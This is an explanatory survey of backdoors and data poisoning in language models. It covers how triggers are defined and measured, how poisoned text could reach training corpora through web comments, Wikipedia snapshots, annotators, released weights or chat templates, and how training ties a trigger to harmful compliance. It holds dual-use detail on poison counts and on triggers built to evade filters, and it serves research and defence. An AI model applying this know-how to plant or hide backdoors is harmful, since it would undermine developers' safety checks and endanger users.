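# Backdoors in language models: how triggers are learned and whether safety training removes them

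## What a backdoor in a language model is

A backdoor in a language model is a learned link between a feature of the input, called the trigger, and a hidden behaviour that the model's developer did not intend. The model behaves normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it might write gibberish or comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, a topic, a file path or the language in which the user writes. Backdoors usually come from poisoning, in which someone places examples in the training data so that the model learns the unwanted behaviour.

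### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. At each position in the training text, the penalty is −log p(next token | tokens so far), and the training algorithm changes the parameters in small steps that lower it. This process is the same wherever a pattern in the text came from. If a certain string in the data reliably precedes gibberish, predicting gibberish after that string lowers the penalty, just as predicting "Paris" after "the capital of France is" does.

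Pretraining applies this rule to an enormous corpus, mostly text from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one open model family. Its models train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, and then, for a shorter stage, on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if filling in a quiz sheet.

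Post-training covers everything that turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token penalty but trains on example prompts with the desired answers. Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those judgements and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing the reward model with a fixed, rule-based check. The check might be whether a sum is right or a command works. SFT corrects the model token by token towards one given answer,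 while the other methods grade whole answers and also push the model away from bad ones.

Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, is part of post-training. It uses far less data than pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for pretraining and the two stages that follow it, compared with about nine days for post-training. But Lambert describes reinforcement learning runs that take up a growing share of the computing budget, and 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Researchers who poison a model and then post-train it have tended to use the simpler sequence of SFT, DPO and sometimes RLVR, so it is unclear how far their results apply to the newest recipes.

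### A formal definition

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on removing unknown backdoors, supplies a compact notation. Write θ for the model's parameters, x for a prompt, and p(y | x, θ) for the probability that the model gives the response y. Let t be the trigger and g(x, t) the prompt after someone has applied the trigger to it, for instance by adding a string or by putting the same request in another language. Now compare two sets of parameters: θ_clean, which results from training on clean data, and θ_poison, which results from training on the same data plus the poisoned examples. If B is the set of responses that show the triggered behaviour, the poisoned model has a backdoor when two conditions hold:

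1. On ordinary prompts x, p(y | x, θ_poison) ≈ p(y | x, θ_clean).
2. On triggered prompts, the probability that y falls in B is high under θ_poison and low under θ_clean.

Both halves of the definition go back to work on image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) required that a backdoored network reach the accuracy its user demands on held-out data, and that its output differ from an honestly trained network's whenever the trigger is present. The second condition needs the comparison with a clean model because, if the unpoisoned model also misbehaves on g(x, t), the odd input explains the behavior without the poison. In practice, researchers can check the ≈ only on samples, since nobody can compare two models on every possible prompt. The clean model also usually exists only in the laboratory, so someone who downloads a finished model has θ_poison but no clean model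 to compare it with.

The definition excludes jailbreaks and adversarial inputs, which exploit weaknesses that no one planted. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse, and attackers find jailbreaks by trial and error or automated search against the finished model. Gu and colleagues made the same distinction for images, describing adversarial inputs (pictures altered slightly so that a network misreads them) as "bugs in non-malicious models". The terms can be confusing because a backdoor can also make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to plant such a "jailbreak backdoor", which an attacker could use without having to search for a prompt. It differs from an ordinary jailbreak under the definition's second condition, that the same trigger should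 have little effect on an unpoisoned model.

The other attack that resembles a backdoor is poisoning without a trigger. Alongside three backdoors, Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour one product over a rival, or to get a factual comparison wrong, for anyone who asked. This breaks the first condition, since an ordinary question on the subject gets an altered answer. The boundary is less clear when a topic can be a trigger. A model that turns hostile whenever a particular company comes up could be classed as either. A reasonable way to sort such cases is by how likely ordinary users and testers are to encounter the behaviour in normal use, with more likely behaviours counting less as backdoors.

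### Measuring a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses three standard measures of a backdoor. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test prompts on which the triggered behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally, so it measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger.

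Suppose a model refuses harmful requests but has a backdoor that makes it comply when a certain phrase is present. A researcher who knows the phrase puts 1,400 harmful requests to it, with these invented results:

| Harmful requests | Number | Refused | Complied | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 1,000 | 996 | 4 | Clean accuracy: 996 / 1,000 = 99.6% |
| With a similar, wrong phrase | 200 | 188 | 12 | Near-trigger accuracy: 188 / 200 = 94% |
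| With the trigger | 200 | 14 | 186 | ASR: 186 / 200 = 93% |

The gap between 0.4% compliance without the trigger and 93% with it shows that compliance depends on the trigger. The 93% alone would not show this, because a model that complied with everything would have an ASR of 100% and no backdoor. The 6% in the middle row suggests that an input close to the trigger sometimes activates the backdoor too.

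Papers define these terms differently, which can mislead readers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) counts an untriggered prompt towards clean accuracy only if the model answers it correctly, so its figure of about 0.88 falls short of 1 because of ordinary mistakes, not because of the backdoor firing without its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a false-trigger rate, the share of untriggered prompts that set off the behaviour (0.4% in the table). *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a triggered prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled answers shows the behaviour. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of doing so, that rule would give an ASR of about 97%, compared with 10% for one answer per prompt. The two figures measure different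 things, so they aren't directly comparable.

When the triggered behaviour is gibberish, researchers use perplexity to detect it automatically. A judge model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text of N tokens is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)). If every token had probability 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. Zhang and colleagues call an answer gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100, which means, loosely, that the typical token had less than a 1% chance. Souly and colleagues compare the average perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger and count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity can't detect harmful compliance, because a harmful answer can be fluent. A second model has to grade those answers, and its errors affect the attack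 success rate (ASR).

### Why ordinary testing misses it

A tester who doesn't know about the phrase in the example can get only the results in the first row of the table. Four failures in a thousand look normal for a safety-trained model, and the same model without the poisoning might well have five. Hu and colleagues conclude from their own models that capability tests on clean inputs don't reveal a backdoor either. Zhang and colleagues found that, without the trigger, models poisoned to write gibberish produced text with perplexity indistinguishable from that of clean models' text.

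To get the third row, the tester would have to guess the trigger. Khilar points out that a small open model has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens and that a trigger can be several tokens long. A three-token trigger has 50,000³, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁴, candidates. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about four years, and a fourth token would increase that to about 200,000 years. The trigger is also unlikely to turn up by accident. If it occurs in one prompt out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of never including it. Even if it appeared once, the tester would only see five unexplained failures instead of four.

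This calculation applies to rare strings and blind guessing. A trigger such as the French language or a formal writing style would come up in any broad set of tests, although the tester would still have to sort the results by that feature to notice the pattern. Loose triggers are also easier to find, because a near match may set them off. A tester who can inspect the model's parameters doesn't have to guess blindly. But the usual practice of running a fixed set of test prompts and averaging the results gives very little protection against a narrow trigger.

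### Early history

The first experiments on backdoors in neural networks were done on image models in 2017. Earlier work on poisoning had mostly aimed to make a model worse overall, which any accuracy test will show. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them, and found that the damage partly survived retraining on Swedish signs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors in face-recognition systems with around 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that an attacker could poison a pretrained language model so that the backdoor still worked after an unsuspecting user fine-tuned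 it for a task such as spam detection. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, poisoned the data used to fine-tune models to follow instructions. As few as 100 poisoned examples were enough to affect tasks that had no poisoned examples of their own, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Removal and suppression

Kurita and colleagues had encountered the problem that matters most for today's assistants, which is that the developer keeps training the model after it has been poisoned. A backdoor has persisted if it still works after this later training. If it stops working, it has been either removed or suppressed. Removal means that the later training has destroyed the learned link between trigger and behaviour, so the model treats the trigger like any other input. Suppression means that the behaviour has stopped but the link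 remains in the parameters, so the behaviour can return. Both give an ASR near zero when the model is tested.

Huang and colleagues showed that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. They planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, and trained it to emit a set phrase when it recognised the trigger, so that they could measure recognition separately from the harmful action. They then trained the model to acknowledge a known trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the user's task. The harmful action almost disappeared, but recognition stayed at 100% in all three models they checked. This is partly because the training rewarded the model for acknowledging the trigger, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary safety training removes the action but leaves the recognition. In a different run, the model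 had returned to normal behaviour, but a readout of its intermediate layers still contained tokens related to the old backdoor. This suggests that part of the backdoor remained, though such a trace may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

When safety training makes the bad behaviour disappear from tests, it may have removed the link between the trigger and the behaviour, or only suppressed its visible effect. If the link is gone, it no longer matters that nobody found the trigger. If it is only suppressed, a single input or another round of training could bring the behaviour back, and a developer who has seen good test results has no particular reason to look for it. Souly and colleagues, who had planted backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, called the existing findings on whether backdoors persist through safety training inconclusive and left the question to later work.

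## How poisoned examples get into training

Poison can enter through the public web text that developers use for pretraining, the human-written examples and judgements they use for post-training, or released weights (a model's parameters) that other developers build on. These routes differ in who can use them and how much that person controls. Anyone can publish a web page, but they have no say over whether it ends up in a training corpus. Someone who uploads a model controls all of its training, but has to get other people to download it.

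### Public web text

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so. One targets image datasets that consist of links. Some of the linked domains expire, and whoever buys one controls what later downloaders receive from it. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with over 400 million images each.

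The other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes periodic downloadable snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on a page when it is copied, and attackers could predict when that would happen. Using 18 months of edit history and making no edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for a snapshot. In the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

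The 6.5% is the average chance that one well-timed edit survives, so an attacker would have to edit every article to alter that much of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that edit limits and bans would probably stop an attack on that scale. A small attack wouldn't face the same obstacle. The estimate is also based on only one attempt per article.

Zhang and colleagues used this figure to argue that their poison rate of 0.1% was realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the open corpus from which they drew their training data, so the share of that corpus open to tampering would be

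0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028,

or about 0.28% (they give 0.27%). This calculation also assumes an edit to every article, and it depends heavily on the corpus. In Dolma 3, the newer corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents. The same 6.5% would then affect about 0.004% of documents.

That small share led Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, to study the rest of the web, and in particular the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a crawled page reaches the final corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

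P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

For the first number, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open corpora, and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with poison in stored copies of the pages. Standard software for extracting the main text kept 71.9% of these comments. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters. Of the pages, 28.8% passed the rule-based checks, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three.

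At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues take the figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues' experiments. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section. The true success rate is probably lower, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites and so couldn't measure what spam filters and moderators would remove. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments let visitors post without an account.

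The filters mostly rejected pages for reasons other than the poison. Pages with poisoned comments passed 5.5% of the time, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The same method ruled out online adverts as a route. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because the content of adverts loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

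One experiment tested poisoning without a trigger by training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one brand over another. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest base model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

### What filters catch

Developers filter web text mainly to improve its quality, and any protection against poison is a side effect. The common filters would affect different kinds of poison:

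| Filter | What it removes | Poison it would tend to catch | Poison it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Near-identical documents | One text posted many times | Text reworded for each page |
| Quality rules and classifiers | Pages with odd symbols, heavy repetition or poor prose | Gibberish | Fluent prose, plausible code |
| Toxicity | Hateful, sexual or violent text | Harmful requests with compliant answers | False claims, unwanted commands |
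| Perplexity | Text that a language model rates as improbable | Gibberish, some rare-string triggers | Fluent text |

Developers also don't always apply the same filters to every data source. Zhang and colleagues point out that the developers of the original OLMo models didn't filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity, so harmful text placed there would have avoided that check.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real poisoned data passes the filters used to prepare training data. Its main test case was Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. A public filtering pipeline for code passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, although two-thirds of the samples the researchers checked by hand were defective. For prose, the pass rate ranged from 0.1%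 to 50.8% depending on the pipeline. Most rejections came from a word-format rule that removed genuine technical documentation even more often. Filtering out high-perplexity text would have made matters worse, because the poisoned text had a lower median perplexity (31) than real web text (42).

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them, which may be more effective against some backdoors. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents. In documents meant to train a model to comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70% of the time but the trigger string only 6.7%. A model can't learn to associate the trigger with compliance from a document that no longer contains the trigger. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably survive more often, and Hu and colleagues have shown that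 poison can be written as ordinary prose.

Even a filter that recognises poison may have to remove almost all of it. If n poisoned documents reach the filter and k are enough to plant a backdoor, the filter's recall, the share of poison it removes, must exceed 1 − k/n. When k is 250, recall must exceed 75% for 1,000 poisoned documents, 97.5% for 10,000 and 99.75% for 100,000. Adding clean text to the corpus doesn't lower these thresholds, because they don't depend on corpus size. Filter errors also tend to come in groups. A style of writing that gets one document past the filter will probably get thousands of others past it, so a filter with 99% recall across many kinds of poison could still miss nearly all of one kind.

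Developers would also struggle to find out how well such a filter works. Two months of crawls in FineWeb, an open pretraining corpus, contain more than 443 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would flag about 443,000 clean documents, along with perhaps 250 poisoned ones. The developer could discard all of these without losing much data, but nobody could read through them to see whether there had been an attack.

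### Checking where data came from

Provenance checks use a document's source and history instead of its content. For datasets of links, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Downloaders can then discard any file that has changed since the dataset's creators collected it. The maintainers of six datasets adopted the idea, but the check also rejects harmless images that have been resized or re-encoded. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

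For Wikipedia, they suggested delaying each snapshot and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps with a page that was malicious from the start, and Common Crawl has no trusted editors. Graf and colleagues therefore propose that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and treat pages as riskier if anyone can post on them.

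### Fine-tuning and preference data

Fewer people can alter post-training data than pretraining data. Contractors supply examples and judgements, and some developers add public datasets. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as usually privately curated and safe, and partly for this reason they limited their attacker to pretraining. Their assumption is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), who work on security at Microsoft, include poisoned datasets among the ways attackers could get a coding agent to run malicious code.

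*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) studied poisoning by the contractors who label the data. It simulated a dishonest annotator by altering part of a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *GREAT* (2025), summarising such work, reports that attackers need to poison 1–5% of the preference data. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), 1,000 poisoned comparisons in one dataset and 2,000 in another were enough to make a reward model favour answers that mentioned a chosen name.

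These percentages are far higher than those for pretraining, but the datasets are small. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 1% is 1,000, which one prolific annotator could plausibly supply. The developer can also check this data better than pretraining data, by recording who wrote each example and asking a second person to judge the same pair. A reviewer who read 1,000 random comparisons from this set would see about ten poisoned ones, but would almost certainly see none in 1,000 random web pages. The reviewer might not recognise the ten, though, since each might look like an ordinary mistake.

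### Released weights

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained and uploaded to a public hub such as Hugging Face. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads a clean model, alters it and republishes it, perhaps under a name similar to a well-known model's. An insider or intruder could also tamper with a model already in use.

An attacker who supplies the model itself avoids the obstacles that limit one who plants poisoned text on the web. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the simulated attacker trained a model on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, then passed it to a developer with clean data. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, without poisoned examples, as Tanveer (2026) did in a study of 18 models, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. A French news report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*,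 describes a researcher who planted a backdoor in an open-weight model for less than $100.

Hubs scan uploads mainly for hidden code, which some file formats can run as the model loads. Security researchers have found malicious files that do this on public hubs. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), scanners and safer formats address this code but don't examine the model's behaviour after loading. It also argues that no scanner could, because a learned rule looks like any other ability until the trigger appears. That seems too strong, given that Khilar found traces of a trigger in a fine-tuned model's weights. But Tanveer notes that users may deploy a downloaded model with access to software tools without any such screening.

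Ordinary software has standards for proving cryptographically who built a package and from what. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) found no equivalent guarantee for the chat template, a file supplied with the model that formats each conversation before the model processes it. Altering this file can produce a hidden behaviour without changing the weights, and the altered files passed Hugging Face's automated scans. Safety training wouldn't remove this behaviour, because the model hasn't learned it. Better records of where model files come from would make tampering after release easier to spot, but they wouldn't reveal poisoned examples that a developer had unknowingly collected from the web.

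### Known incidents

There is little evidence of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had bought lapsed domains to poison two image datasets. They found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only serving adverts. In 2025, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator wrote in *Poison in the Pipeline* that there were still few well-documented cases of data poisoning.

Deliberately corrupted text has since turned up in real corpora. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 564 distinct documents from three anti-AI sites in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026, and one earlier page in FineWeb. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain, and the rest came from sites that trap crawlers in endless pages of machine-generated nonsense. The text consists of errors and nonsense, not examples that pair a trigger with a behaviour. The researchers didn't train a model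 on it, so its effect is unknown.

Other reported cases have weaker evidence or don't involve poisoned training data. The security company Lakera says a short string switched off the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4 at its release, and suggests that jailbreak prompts posted on X had got into the training data. That would be close to an accidental backdoor, but the cause is unconfirmed. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays the story of a writer who published an invented web page about hot-dog-eating journalists, which leading chatbots repeated within 24 hours. Pretraining takes weeks, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through web search. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites malware in a popular Hugging Face repository in May 2026, which is a different problem from behaviour learned in training. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public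 Safety in China* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports a covert trade in poisoning and backdoors but names no affected model.

None of these is a confirmed case of an outsider using training data to plant a triggered behaviour in a commercial model. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most companies don't publish their training data and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a narrow trigger.

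## How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

A backdoor builds up over many training steps, each of which moves the model's parameters slightly.

### One training step

Suppose a poisoned fine-tuning example pairs a harmful request and a trigger with an answer that starts "Sure". Suppose also that, before training on this example, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 and "Sorry" a probability of 0.95. The penalty on "Sure" is then −log 0.02, or about 3.9.

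To get these probabilities, the model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The change in the scores that lowers the penalty fastest is the target minus the prediction:

g = e_y − p

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, and e_y is a list with 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for every other token. In the example, g is +0.98 for "Sure" and −0.95 for "Sorry", so the step raises the score for "Sure" and lowers the score for "Sorry". The correction shrinks as the error does, so once the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.99, another copy of the example changes very little.

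Training changes the scores by changing the parameters that produce them. The last layer computes the scores by multiplying a matrix W by the hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. If g is the correction to the scores, one step of size η adds η·g·hᵀ to W. The training algorithm also uses the chain rule to compute corrections for the earlier layers, and in full fine-tuning almost every parameter changes slightly.

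Some of the weight changes are specific to the trigger. In small fine-tuned models, Khilar found that the changes to early layers acted unusually strongly on the trigger's own tokens, enough to identify a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model families. But the backdoor doesn't depend on these changes to work. When Khilar restored every weight examined to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97.

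### Why clean examples matter

A step on one example also changes the model's output on others. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) set out a way to analyse this, and Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, worked it out token by token. Let u be the example the model trains on and o another prompt with a possible answer. For one small step,

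change in log p(o) ≈ η (g_o · g_u)(h_o · h_u) + a term for the earlier layers.

Each dot product is large when the two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The step therefore affects o most when the two prompts produce similar hidden states and have the same tokens as possible outputs. The second term also grows with the number of tokens the two texts share.

A training step on a poisoned example also makes the model more likely to comply with the same harmful request without the trigger, because the two prompts share nearly all their tokens and probably produce similar hidden states. A model trained only on poisoned examples would therefore tend to become more compliant in general.

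A clean example that pairs the untriggered request with a refusal pushes the other way. Write h_t for the hidden state with the trigger and h_c for the one without it. If the two corrections are equally strong, their combined effect on the last layer changes the compliance score of a new prompt, with hidden state h, in proportion to

(h_t − h_c) · h.

When one training prompt contains the trigger and the other doesn't, the effects of what they have in common cancel out and the effect of the trigger remains, so the model starts learning to behave differently when the trigger is present.

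Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured what happens without the clean half. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same trigger in the system message (the instructions that precede a conversation). They did this for four triggers and then asked general questions unrelated to finance. "Penalty" in this table means an added training term that kept the model close to its original behaviour when there was no system message:

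| Trigger | Misaligned answers with trigger | Without trigger | With trigger, after penalty | Without trigger, after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| Number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

Without the penalty, the model became misaligned in almost every context, so the code and the number hardly worked as triggers. With the penalty, the misaligned behaviour was mostly confined to triggered prompts, where it was about as common as without the penalty. The figures for untriggered prompts are averaged over several system messages, most of which the penalty never covered, so its effect spread to new contexts.

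A developer can also get this effect by mixing the model's own earlier answers into the training data as ordinary examples. Zhao and colleagues found that this worked about as well as a special penalty in separate experiments on harmless verbal habits and on cheating at coding tests. For a Llama model trained to mention goblins under one system message, the rate of goblin mentions under other messages fell from 50.5% to 5.4%.

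The persona leaked least of the four triggers, which fits a wider pattern in their results. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a behaviour stayed more confined to its training context when that context produced internal states further from the model's default ones. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other. Ren and colleagues' formula similarly predicts less spillover when hidden states are less alike.

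Attack experiments usually include clean examples on purpose, to show the model behaving normally when the trigger is absent. For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues paired each harmful request that had a trigger and a compliant answer with one that had no trigger and a refusal. They also added harmless conversations. In pretraining, an attacker doesn't need to add clean examples, because the rest of the corpus already consists of ordinary text followed by more ordinary text.

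### A two-parameter model

A toy model separates the two things that training changes, namely how common the behaviour is in general and how much the trigger adds. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any experiment. Let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let

P(bad behaviour) = σ(b + w·t), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Start with b = −4 and w = 0, so that the behaviour has a probability of 1.8% with or without the trigger. Let y be 1 for a training example that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. The gradients of the penalty L are

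∂L/∂b = P − y and ∂L/∂w = (P − y)·t.

Clean examples have t = 0, so they contribute no gradient to w, however many there are. Each poisoned example has t = 1 and y = 1, so it raises w by η(1 − P).

Now hold b at −4, as if plentiful clean examples kept correcting it. Write z = b + w for the triggered score and n for the number of poisoned examples so far. Treating the steps as continuous,

dz/dn = η(1 − σ(z)) = η / (1 + e^z).

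Rearranging and integrating from the starting score gives

n = (1/η) ∫ from −4 to z of (1 + e^s) ds = (1/η) [z + 4 + e^z − e^(−4)].

With a step size of 0.1, the triggered probability reaches one half (z = 0) after 10 × (4 + 1 − 0.02), or about 50, poisoned examples. Reaching w = 8 takes 10 × (8 + 54.6 − 0.02), or about 626.

| w | Probability with trigger | Probability without trigger | Poisoned examples |
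|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 1.8 | 10% | 1.8% | 19 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.8% | 50 |
| 6.2 | 90% | 1.8% | 152 |
| 8 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 626 |

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, so fifty poisoned examples have the same effect among a thousand clean ones as among a billion. The later rows require many more examples because each correction shrinks as the model's error shrinks.

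Without clean examples, nothing keeps b low. Poisoned examples give b and w identical gradients, so the two rise equally. By the time the triggered probability reaches 98.2%, b has risen from −4 to 0 and the untriggered probability is 50%. This is the kind of leakage that Zhao and colleagues measured. At the start, it takes about 55 clean examples to cancel one poisoned example's push on b. Any realistic pretraining corpus far exceeds that ratio. With the one-to-one mix common in fine-tuning experiments, b would rise at first, then fall back as w came to account for the triggered behaviour.

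Wan and colleagues used a larger model of the same type, with one weight for each word or phrase, to reason about which poisoned examples would have the most effect. In this model, the gradient on the trigger's weight is also the model's error multiplied by the number of times the trigger appears.

Real networks differ from the toy model in ways that affect its predictions:

- Nobody supplies t. The network has to learn to detect the trigger, and its detector can respond partly to partial matches.
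- Clean examples move parameters that the trigger also uses. In the toy model they never touch w, so a backdoor would survive any amount of clean training, whereas some real ones fade.
- A common trigger also turns up in clean data. Those examples have t = 1 and y = 0, and they push w back down.
- Grouping matters. Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples when each training batch contained many of them. They suggest that it needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but left this for further study.

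The figure of 50 also depends on the chosen step size, and would double if the step size were halved. The number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the training data, a prediction that experiments can test.

### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string that ordinary text almost never contains. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared eight triggers for making a model mention a car company. An out-of-place word raised the rate of mentions by 97 percentage points in one model and 99 in another. A common polite word raised it by only 7 and 3 points. Based on the toy model, this may be because the polite word also appears in many clean examples that don't mention the company.

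Triggers can also be properties of a whole text. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists earlier attacks that used sentence structure, writing style or paraphrasing by a particular language model as the trigger. For instance, a classifier might misjudge every review that opens with a subordinate clause. No word in such a review is unusual, so a search for odd strings wouldn't find the trigger.

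A topic or date can also be a trigger. Wan and colleagues used the name of a fictional spy, so that any text about the character activated the backdoor. Fu and colleagues stated the current year at the end of each prompt. They used two earlier years for clean examples and two later years for the 3% of examples they poisoned by rewarding worse answers.

The trigger can also be ordinary text that users include without knowing its effect. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, which an agent working on that company's computers would encounter in normal use. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the unwanted command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, compared with 10.5% of prompts containing a rare string. However, the path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in a block of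 background text next to an unrelated task. The gap may partly reflect how much weight the agent gives to each part of the prompt.

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trigger can also be a word in the model's own previous answer. The user first asks an innocent question that leads the model to use the word, then makes a harmful request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues trained four models on matched pairs of conversations that differed in whether the earlier answer contained the word. With 5–20% of the 1,000 training examples poisoned, the models complied with 84–100% of harmful requests once the word had appeared. After ordinary opening conversations, they still refused 96–100%. The compliance figures count only conversations in which the model produced the word, and in one case there were just 44 of these. Checking the user's messages for triggers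 wouldn't catch this backdoor, because they contain none.

### How precisely the model learns the trigger

Poisoned data can fit many rules for when to produce the behaviour. If every poisoned example contains the same two-word name, the model could learn the exact name, either word alone or any similar name as the trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tested this case. Each word alone activated the backdoor, but less often than the full name, and reversing the words substantially reduced the attack success rate. Phrases with similar internal representations also activated the backdoor.

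Token overlap in Ren and colleagues' formula could explain why single words work as triggers, but it doesn't depend on word order. The sensitivity to order must come from later processing, where the hidden state depends on how the words combine.

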